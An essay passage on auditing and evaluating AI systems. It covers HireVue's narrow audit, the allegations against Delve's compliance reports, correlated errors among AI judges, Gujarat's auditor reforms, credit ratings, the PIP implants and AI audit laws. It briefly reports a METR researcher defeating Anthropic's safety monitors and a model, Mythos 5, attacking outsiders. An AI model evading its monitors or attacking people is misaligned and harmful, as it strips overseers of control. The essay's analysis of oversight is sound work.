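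When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as any member of the public. They usually tested a model once and rarely examined how the company made decisions. Developers often changed their systems afterwards without inviting the evaluators back. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in its full sense did not yet exist, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026 with enough investment. They guessed early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, but marked both dates as uncertain.

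METR's later work at Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into these levels. The researcher had deeper access than level 1 requires, but the exercise covered only one of the company's safeguards. Level 2 would also involve work such as rerunning the company's tests and reviewing its release decisions. An assessment can be deep but narrow or broad but shallow, and readers can't tell which from a single number unless the auditor also publishes the scope.

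The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Some of its many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would presumably carry out these audits, so they have an interest in demand for them. The paper concedes that level 1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards, which I think is the main weakness of the recommendation. The entry "independently safety tested: yes" on a purchasing checklist could as easily be "audited: yes", and few buyers would learn that the auditor had relied mostly on what the company told it.

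### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants' recorded video interviews. In January 2021 it announced that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, a practice that had drawn criticism. At the same time it publicised an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In its press release, HireVue quoted the auditors as finding that the company's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

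The audit was much narrower than that sentence suggests, covering only ready-made assessments for early-career applicants. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who had read the audit report, objected that the auditors had not examined the products that had drawn criticism, including the facial analysis. An employer using a custom HireVue assessment to hire experienced engineers would have learned almost nothing about it from the audit.

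The quoted sentence is also limited to fairness and bias. Software that scored applicants by tossing a coin would treat every group equally, but its scores would be useless for choosing whom to hire. An employer who took "work as advertised" as evidence that the scores predicted job performance would have been relying on something the sentence doesn't cover.

The auditors may have accurately described what they examined. But HireVue chose which sentence to quote in its press release, and many more people will have seen that release than the audit.

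### Delve and the near-identical reports

Nobody disputed that HireVue had been audited. The accusations against Delve, the compliance start-up through which LiteLLM got its certifications, go further. Delve helps companies prepare for audits such as SOC 2, in which an accounting firm examines a company's security controls and reports on whether they are sound. Large American customers often require a SOC 2 report from their software suppliers. The accounting firm must be independent, so whoever sets up the controls can't also vouch for them.

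*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), published in March 2026, accuses the company Delve of producing auditors' conclusions itself and sending them to firms that approved them without real checks. DeepDelver is an anonymous group of Delve customers who say they compared notes after a spreadsheet of the company's confidential audit reports became public. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the central allegation is that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, with the same grammatical errors and nonsensical descriptions and only the client's name and logo changed. The group also says draft reports contained test procedures and conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence.

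One group member also describes being a Delve client. Delve allegedly cut its price for SOC 2 from $15,000 to $6,000 during the sales call, with a second certification and a security test included. The client's public "trust page" listed a full set of security measures before any work had begun, including data-recovery exercises that never took place. The platform supplied minutes of board meetings that had not happened, and the client accepted them. The member admits knowing that some of the adopted policies were untrue, and says the client went along partly because Delve had so many well-known clients. If that account is accurate, clients were treating each other's decision to use Delve as evidence that someone had checked it.

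Delve denies the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says the company doesn't conduct audits or issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions. Clients can choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. Delve attributes the similar wording to standard frameworks and to templates supplied by auditors, and says the ready-made minutes were templates for clients to correct. In a later statement, Delve said the anonymous allegations relied on fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots.

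Similar wording is weak evidence by itself, since hundreds of small software companies may well have similar controls and use the same template to describe them. Identical mistakes would be harder to explain if auditors had examined each company, because at least a few auditors should have noticed and corrected them. According to Delve's response, clients receive a draft report to edit before the auditors test the controls. A draft that described only the company's systems would be harmless, so the dispute depends largely on whether the drafts already contained the auditors' findings, which should be clear from reading them.

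No single client or customer was likely to notice the alleged pattern, because each would normally see only one report. It became visible when someone could compare hundreds of them. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which oversees SOC 2 audits, now treats such repetition as a warning sign. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says that failing to design an audit around the client's own risks can lead to identical reports, sample sizes and test procedures.

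The accusations had consequences before any court considered them. By early April, Delve was no longer part of the start-up programme Y Combinator. The Tech (2026), the student newspaper at MIT, where the founders had studied, calls this a removal, while one of the founders described it as "parting ways". In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced that the company would seek both certifications again through a competitor of Delve and was looking for independent auditors.

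Contractors whose data was exposed in the Mercor breach have also sued. According to ComplianceHub, a class action in Texas federal court names Delve, Mercor and LiteLLM as defendants. The amended complaint, filed on 5 April 2026, alleges that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports. ComplianceHub stresses that these claims are unproven and that no court had found any defendant liable. Another class action followed in California on 21 April. *Mercor Data Breach*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Hausfeld, mentions LiteLLM but not Delve.

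Even if the reports were false, it would be hard to show that they contributed to the breach. Mercor wasn't a Delve client and was linked to Delve only through LiteLLM. The plaintiffs would probably have to show that Mercor relied on LiteLLM's certifications, and that a proper audit would have found the weaknesses that let the attackers in. An auditor might well have objected to storing the publishing passwords where every step of the pipeline could read them, but many honest audits would have missed the unpinned scanner.

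IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies may be liable if they relied on certifications that turn out to be flawed.

### Do evaluators lend legitimacy to the companies they test?

Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) believe that even honest outside evaluations do harm. They argue that a company building something so dangerous should have to prove it safe. When outsiders test each model instead, development continues unless someone finds a problem, and the public has to prove the danger. The company can also look responsible by calling the evaluators its partners.

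The campaigners also deny that the evaluators are independent. Companies decide who gets early access, when, and under what confidentiality terms, and many evaluators used to work for them. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts free access to the companies' models and credit for running them. Its chief executive acknowledged in an interview that its early work, done under non-disclosure agreements, was not meaningful oversight.

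Evaluators reply that they learn things nobody else outside the companies can. The exercise at Anthropic supports this, since neither a journalist nor a customer could have tested the company's internal monitors. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Preparing for outside review can also help, since Anthropic found the fourth incident, which it had overlooked, while collecting material for METR.

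The campaigners are right that companies control access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that AISI did not get to test the model before its launch on 1 September 2026, although similar American organisations did. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, and AISI had no power to insist on access. The reason is unclear. AISI had recently disclosed Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders, so the exclusion might look like a punishment, but AISI's highest-risk cybersecurity tests were also still on hold at the time, and ITPro reports fears of growing protectionism among American developers.

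Despite this dependence, evaluators have published critical findings. AISI published a damaging account of Mythos 5's behaviour, and METR reported that its researcher had defeated Anthropic's monitors. METR has also negotiated better terms on publication, and it has tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without the developer's involvement. Testing without the developer is possible only after a model's release, and it lacks the internal access that made the Anthropic exercise valuable.

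The charge of lending legitimacy applies more to HireVue's audit than to the work of METR or AISI, because HireVue publicized a broad sentence from a narrow audit. METR and AISI state the limits of their findings prominently, but that may not be enough. People often overlook disclaimers, and a developer can truthfully announce that outside experts tested its model without saying how little they could conclude.

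I think the evaluators make the better case about whether their work is useful, but the campaigners make the better case about who controls it. Abandoning evaluations, as the campaigners propose, would leave the public with only the developers' own accounts. Without evaluations, the faults in Anthropic's monitors would probably not have become public. But as long as access is voluntary, a developer can exclude the evaluator it expects to be toughest and still say that others tested the model.

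## Do more checkers, or more independent ones, solve the problem?

How much it helps to use several checkers instead of one depends on whether they are independent, either statistically or financially. Checkers are statistically independent when a mistake by one doesn't make another more likely to make the same mistake. They are financially independent when they don't rely on money from the companies they check. Two charities that take no money from AI developers are financially independent, but they may still use the same automated judge and overlook the same harms.

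### What a second checker adds

Suppose that two checkers each miss a proportion *p* of unsafe products. The chance that both miss the same one is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The correlation ρ (rho) measures how much two checkers' misses overlap. It is 0 when the checkers are independent and 1 when they always miss the same flawed products. If each checker misses 10% of flawed products, two independent checkers both miss 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 5.5%, because the second has a 55% chance of missing a flaw that the first has missed.

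It also matters who decides which verdict counts. If a product has to pass both checks, an unsafe one gets through only when both checkers miss the flaw. But if the developer may publish whichever verdict is favourable, an unsafe product can get through when either checker misses the flaw.

| Correlation | Unsafe products that pass both checks | Unsafe products that pass at least one |
|---|---|---|
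| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

A developer who can choose which verdict to use therefore gets more false assurance from two checkers than from one, and the most when the checkers are independent. With ten independent checkers to choose from, an unsafe product has a 65% chance of passing at least one.

Requiring a pass from every checker also means failing more safe products. If each checker wrongly fails 5% of safe products, two independent checkers together will fail nearly 10%. A majority vote among three independent checkers makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single checker, missing 2.8% of unsafe products and wrongly failing 0.7% of safe ones. But these figures assume that the checkers err independently, and software engineers learned in the 1980s that this assumption can easily fail.

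### Twenty-seven programs

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other, and a computer takes the majority answer. A simpler arrangement with two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. The method's promised reliability depended on the programs failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

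They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides, from simulated radar readings, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

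The students' common faults in the first analysis all involved programs from both universities, so they didn't come from a shared classroom. Many came from the geometry. For example, a program can tell whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that other programs might behave differently, and they thought N-version programming could still be useful, though less reliable than the theory predicted. Some supporters of the technique attacked their experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately.

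Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the entry test.

| | Students (1986) | AI coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
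| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected from independent failures | about 126 | about 115 |

Many of the agents' programs made the same mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, even though a smaller circle may contain them.

Majority voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, and groups of three failed on an average of 131. But one program, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and any two sound programs could outvote it. Voting could not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs made it, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

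*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar pattern on 224 programming problems with code from twelve models. Mixing models helped only partly. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a majority vote among five of these programs gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

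### Why separate checkers miss the same flaws

Checkers can make the same mistakes without sharing anything, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose that four in five unsafe products have an obvious flaw that every checker catches, and one in five has a subtle flaw that each checker has an even chance of missing. Each checker then misses 10% of unsafe products. Two checkers that share nothing will both miss 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 5%, of unsafe products, which is five times the 1% expected if their misses were statistically independent and gives a correlation of 0.44 between their misses.

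A shared standard can have the same effect. According to Ron and colleagues, the researchers Eckhardt and Lee argued that teams working from the same specification tend to misread its unclear parts in the same way. Auditors who follow the same procedure have this problem too. Two separate audits of the certificate authority eMudhra missed the same weak keys.

### How often AI models share mistakes

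Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another set, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

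Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, and if the answer key has a mistake, every model that answers correctly is marked as making the same error.

Shared mistakes matter most when one model grades another's answers. A judge will pass a wrong answer that it would also have given, so the judges in this study overrated models less accurate than themselves. They underrated more accurate models because they marked some of those models' right answers wrong.

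Some leaderboards try to prevent favouritism by leaving the judge out of the ranking. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes. In the study, nine models marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key. One judge from the Qwen family passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model. Yet the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the same questions, 51% to 41%.

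The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, even when accuracy was controlled for. This doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks. Proving that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, models will share more blind spots as their mistakes become harder for people to find.

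### What a panel of judges is worth

Several recent studies estimate how much information a panel of AI judges provides. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Adding judges can't raise the effective number above 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges, so a correlation of 0.4 limits any panel to the equivalent of 2.5 independent judges. The table gives results from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026); *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops; and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026).

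| Study | Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Kohli's judges classified how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the panel's majority was right 72% of the time, while a majority of independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. The best single judge did almost as well as the whole panel, and on a second set it did better, by 84% to 78%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

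People also disagreed about many of these sentences, so some of the judges' "errors" are debatable. But difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7–14% of the panel's shortfall on the main set. The models seem to have blind spots of their own that difficulty doesn't explain.

A panel's effective number of independent judges doesn't predict how often its majority will be right. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members, although it was equivalent to fewer than three independent judges.

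Hossain and colleagues tested GPT, Claude and Grok models as judges. On a general set of comparisons, each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. On a set of comparisons about safety, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than the models' average of 71%.

Weaker judges can help a panel because they make different mistakes. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was the most accurate on the safety comparisons, at 71%. On the general set, however, GPT, Claude and Grok did better without the weaker judges (93.3% against 91.5%).

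It is less clear whether choosing judges from different companies helps. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between leading models from the same company and those from different companies.

Petri 2.0's three judges also come from different companies. If each missed 10% of harmful transcripts and their misses had a correlation of 0.56, any two would both miss about 6%. None of these studies tested Petri, so the real figure could be quite different. Testers could estimate it by having people label a sample of transcripts and checking which harms more than one judge misses.

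A different kind of check often adds more than another check of the same kind. A hospital that already has three benchmark scores for its chatbot would probably learn more from having a doctor read fifty of the chatbot's conversations than from a fourth score.

### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

If every auditor depends on the companies it audits, they all have a reason to err in the same direction, and hiring more auditors doesn't correct that. The best evidence on how to change this comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

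From 1996, Gujarat required its more polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certification for false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the usual price of an audit was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

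Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, nearly twice the usual price.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
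- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust in their smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report false compliance.

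Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives, not from choosing better auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly, probably because those plants had started so far above it. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator reformed its system in 2015 and required random assignment of auditors.

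The researchers tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The repeat readings were probably important too, since a plant could otherwise have bribed its randomly assigned auditor. Even if only one reading in five is checked, an auditor who fakes ten readings has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them is checked.

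### Could AI audits work the same way?

AI developers could pay into a common fund, a public body could assign the auditors, and a second team could repeat a random sample of the tests. Repeating tests would work well for something measurable, such as how often a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, but less well where two careful auditors could reach different verdicts.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but few organisations can examine an advanced AI model in depth. The plants also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the study. AI developers would have less reason to respond to honest audits if nobody acted on the findings.

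*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks at how nine high-risk industries divide auditing between government and private firms. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those needing deep access to a model. Private firms could do more of the other work, such as auditing a company's management and security, under public supervision. Large jurisdictions might need hundreds of public employees for this, funded by both public budgets and industry fees. The study doesn't measure which arrangement works best.

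Fully public auditing would remove the commercial pressure, but Stein and colleagues warn that the most independent auditors may be slower and less efficient than private ones. Delays matter for AI because an auditor's verdict goes out of date quickly.

### What a third rating agency did

Competition is another possible remedy, since careless auditors might lose business to careful ones. But companies that choose their own auditors may prefer lenient ones.

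Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's and S&P dominated the business for decades, until a third agency, Fitch, won a substantial share. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that the older agencies' ratings rose as competition from Fitch increased. Those ratings also matched the market's view of borrowers less closely and predicted defaults less well.

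One plausible explanation is that a borrower has more influence over its agency when it can go to another. But Fitch may also have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. Four years later, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, still treated it as an open question whether agencies protect their reputations or yield to pressure from borrowers.

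A study of government debt ratings suggests that the effect of competition depends on the competitor and on regulation. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. Stronger regulatory pressure weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

Competition between AI evaluators could therefore help if buyers chose the evaluator and could tell good work from bad. If developers choose the evaluator, a new one may mostly give them another verdict to pick from.

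### Who pays for AI evaluation

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for its assessments. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes AI assurance, has a broader policy of taking no donations from corporations, including AI developers, according to its publication fathomai.

Other checkers have closer ties to the companies whose models they test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems created by Epoch AI. The public learned of this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and Epoch kept some problems back to check whether it had.

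In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive. Scale AI sells training data and runs its own leaderboards, and its researchers created SWE-bench Pro, the programming benchmark that OpenAI now recommends. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a company whose open-source tool helps developers test AI applications for security problems. The tool works on models from both OpenAI and its rivals. Anthropic, by contrast, handed Petri to a non-profit.

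OpenAI's and Meta's purchases create conflicts of interest, because a company that owns a checker gains if its own models do well, but they are not evidence that anyone has changed a result. The Gujarat researchers knew from the start that plants paid their auditors, but they could demonstrate bias only after engineers had repeated the readings.

Such comparisons can be hard to interpret, as FrontierMath shows. OpenAI had reported that o3 solved about 25% of the problems, but when Epoch tested the public version in April 2025, it solved about 10%. The gap could reflect differences in testing rather than bias, since OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems, and the public model was not the version it had originally tested. A better test of bias would compare how models from OpenAI and other companies score on the problems OpenAI had seen and on those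 Epoch had withheld.

Researchers could make similar comparisons for the other two. They could have people label a set of outputs from several companies' models and see whether Promptfoo overlooks more problems in OpenAI's. They could also check whether Meta's models rank higher on Scale AI's leaderboards than on similar ones elsewhere. Until someone does this, the ownership is a good reason to look for bias but doesn't show how much there is.

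Checkers that take no money from developers can have other biases. A charity whose donors worry about dangerous AI, for example, may be quicker to see danger. People with an obvious conflict of interest can also be right, as Cohere's researchers were about several of Arena's faults.

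## What changes when a law depends on one checker?

Companies can't ignore a checker they distrust if the law requires its verdict. The checker therefore keeps its customers even if nobody learns much from its work. Credit ratings are the clearest example, because American regulators wrote them into financial rules for decades and then tried to remove them.

### The regulatory licence

Frank Partnoy, an American law professor, set out the idea of the *regulatory licence* in a 1999 article on credit rating agencies. A rating can be worth money because it tells investors how likely a borrower is to repay, and also because it changes what the law lets investors do. That legal right is the regulatory licence.

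Suppose a company wants to borrow $100 million, and every investor already knows how risky it is. Pension funds may legally hold only highly rated bonds, and the company's interest rate would fall by half a percentage point if they could lend to it too. A high rating would then save the company $500,000 a year, so the company will pay well for one even though the rating contains no new information.

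American rules of this kind date from 1936, when regulators barred banks from holding bonds that the rating manuals classed as "speculative". In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, began using the ratings of a few recognised agencies to set how much capital brokers must hold. The economist Lawrence White told the Senate in August 2009 that more than 70 years of such rules had made three agencies central to the bond market.

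*Unfinished Business*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, describes how the credit rating business changed. Agencies once sold their ratings to investors, but they began charging borrowers when borrowers needed ratings to reach large investors. Borrowers then used competition between the agencies to get lower standards. The legal demand for official ratings also held back rival forms of credit analysis.

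The law is probably only part of the explanation. Court records show that reliance on ratings was already growing before 1930, and cheap photocopying later made ratings harder to sell to investors, who could share copies for free.

Opp, Opp and Harris (2010), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, modelled when a paid agency will stop doing careful work. A much simpler version with invented figures shows the logic. An agency can rate 100 borrowers, of which 60 are sound, and checking each one costs $20,000. An accurate high rating is worth $200,000 to a sound borrower because investors can then tell it from the others. Any high rating, accurate or not, also brings a legal advantage worth *L*. If the agency can charge the full value of a rating, its profits are:

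- careful ratings: 60 × ($200,000 + *L*) − 100 × $20,000
- high ratings for everyone, with no checks: 100 × *L*

The two are equal when *L* is $250,000. Above that, the agency earns more by checking nobody. Real agencies also worry about lawsuits and future business, but Opp and colleagues concluded that a large enough regulatory advantage can lead agencies to merely sell inflated ratings.

### Taking ratings out of the law

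Before the 2008 financial crisis, the rating agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. *Ratings Reform* (2011), a law review article, explains why critics disagreed about the remedy. Some saw the agencies as gatekeepers and wanted to reduce their conflicts of interest by making them easier to sue or limiting borrowers' choice of agency. Others saw ratings as regulatory licences and wanted to remove them from the rules. White favoured removal, and warned that regulating the agencies more closely would discourage new methods and protect the incumbents.

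The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings with their own standards of creditworthiness. Under the bank regulators' standard, a bank must judge for itself whether a borrower has adequate capacity to pay. It may consult ratings but can't rely on them alone. The SEC also removed ratings from its rules on money-market funds and brokers' capital.

Ratings were harder to remove where regulators needed a number. State insurance regulators, whom the federal act did not cover, had already begun in 2009 to replace ratings of mortgage securities with loss estimates from the investment firm PIMCO, and later from its competitor BlackRock. Because the regulators chose the checker, borrowers could no longer shop for a favourable assessment. But insurers across the country now depended on one firm's estimates for each type of security.

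When the Federal Reserve set up emergency programmes to buy corporate bonds in 2020, it again used the major agencies' ratings to decide which companies qualified. By the SEC's count, Moody's, S&P and Fitch still issue more than 90% of ratings. Some critics blame this on regulators, who left many references to ratings in their rules. But investors' private contracts often refer to ratings too, so the agencies would probably have kept much of their business anyway.

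Dodd–Frank's attempt to make the rating agencies easier to sue failed within days. The act exposed them to liability as experts if a bond's sales documents quoted their ratings, so in July 2010 they refused to be quoted. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for some bonds backed by car loans and similar debts, so companies could not sell those bonds until the SEC waived the requirement, at first temporarily and then indefinitely. Because the law required the agencies' ratings, they could defeat a reform by withholding them.

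### PIP's implants and TÜV Rheinland

The law may also require a check that is too weak to catch fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that made breast implants, needed a CE mark to sell them in the EU. A manufacturer uses this mark to declare that a product meets EU requirements. PIP's implants also needed approval from a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has authorised to check products. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier.

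TÜV Rheinland had to examine the implant's design file, assess PIP's quality system and inspect the company periodically. According to the EU's Court of Justice, it visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, always by appointment. It never inspected the company's business records or had an implant tested.

PIP was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and staff hid the evidence before inspections. Comparing PIP's purchases with its sales could have exposed the fraud, because the company bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. The French medicines regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants. By then, surgeons had given PIP implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world.

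The women had relied on TÜV Rheinland without dealing with it, so courts had to decide whether it owed them anything. One German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled in her case that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court left national law to determine when notified bodies were liable to patients. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland cause for suspicion.

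French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 a court in Toulon ruled that it was, and in 2015 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence overturned that ruling. France's highest civil court annulled the appeal decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, where the Court of Appeal found in 2021 that the certifier had been negligent.

The EU has since required notified bodies to inspect such manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. These rules address two of the weaknesses PIP exploited, though five years is a long gap between unannounced inspections. Manufacturers still choose and pay their notified body.

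### How AI laws use checkers

The table compares five laws and proposals that would give an AI checker's verdict legal force.

| Rule | What triggers a check | Who performs it | What a pass confers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An employer uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion | An independent auditor | Permission to use the tool for a year, whatever the audit found |
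| EU AI Act | A company puts a high-risk system on the market | Usually the company itself, sometimes a notified body | The CE mark and access to the EU market |
| Illinois SB 315 | A company is a large frontier developer, with audits every year from 2028 | An independent auditor | Fulfilment of a yearly duty |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | A developer volunteers | A private body approved by the state | A defence against some injury lawsuits |
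| US federal pre-release testing | A company prepares to release one of the most capable models | Federal agencies | Officially nothing, but in practice the government's consent |

Under *Local Law 144*, an auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group of candidates by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. Federal guidelines treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city law sets no minimum. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the employer might still lose a discrimination lawsuit.

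The city has enforced the law since July 2023, but few employers appear to have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does so.

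New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. When a city barely enforces an audit requirement, employers gain little from the legal right an audit gives them, so they have little reason to buy even a lenient one.

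The *EU AI Act* relies mainly on providers to assess their own systems, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. Notified bodies check some biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. If the hospital's chatbot diagnosed patients, it would probably need a check by a notified body, which its maker would choose and pay, as PIP did.

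Companies that follow the EU's official technical standards may presume that they comply with the matching parts of the law. A gap in a standard could therefore pass to every company that follows it, whoever performs the check. The rules for high-risk AI were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

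The law firm Morrison Foerster calls Illinois's SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The value of these audits will depend heavily on whether auditors go beyond the lowest AI Assurance Level, which relies mostly on the company's own statements.

*California's SB 813* offered developers legal protection instead of imposing a duty. Private verifiers would set standards with the state's approval, and a developer that met them could cite its compliance as a defence if sued over an injury. Supporters of such schemes, including the non-profit Fathom, argue that private verifiers can update their standards faster than legislatures can.

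The protection could also be a valuable regulatory licence. Suppose a chatbot's developer faces a 2% chance of $200 million in claims, an expected cost of $4 million. A defence that defeats three-quarters of the claims is worth $3 million to the developer, even if the verifier does nothing to make the chatbot safer. If the verifier makes a mistake, injured patients bear much of the cost. Developers could also shop for a lenient verifier, as borrowers shopped for lenient rating agencies.

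### Federal testing before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine frontier models before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security, an American law and policy site, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from an existing or new statute.

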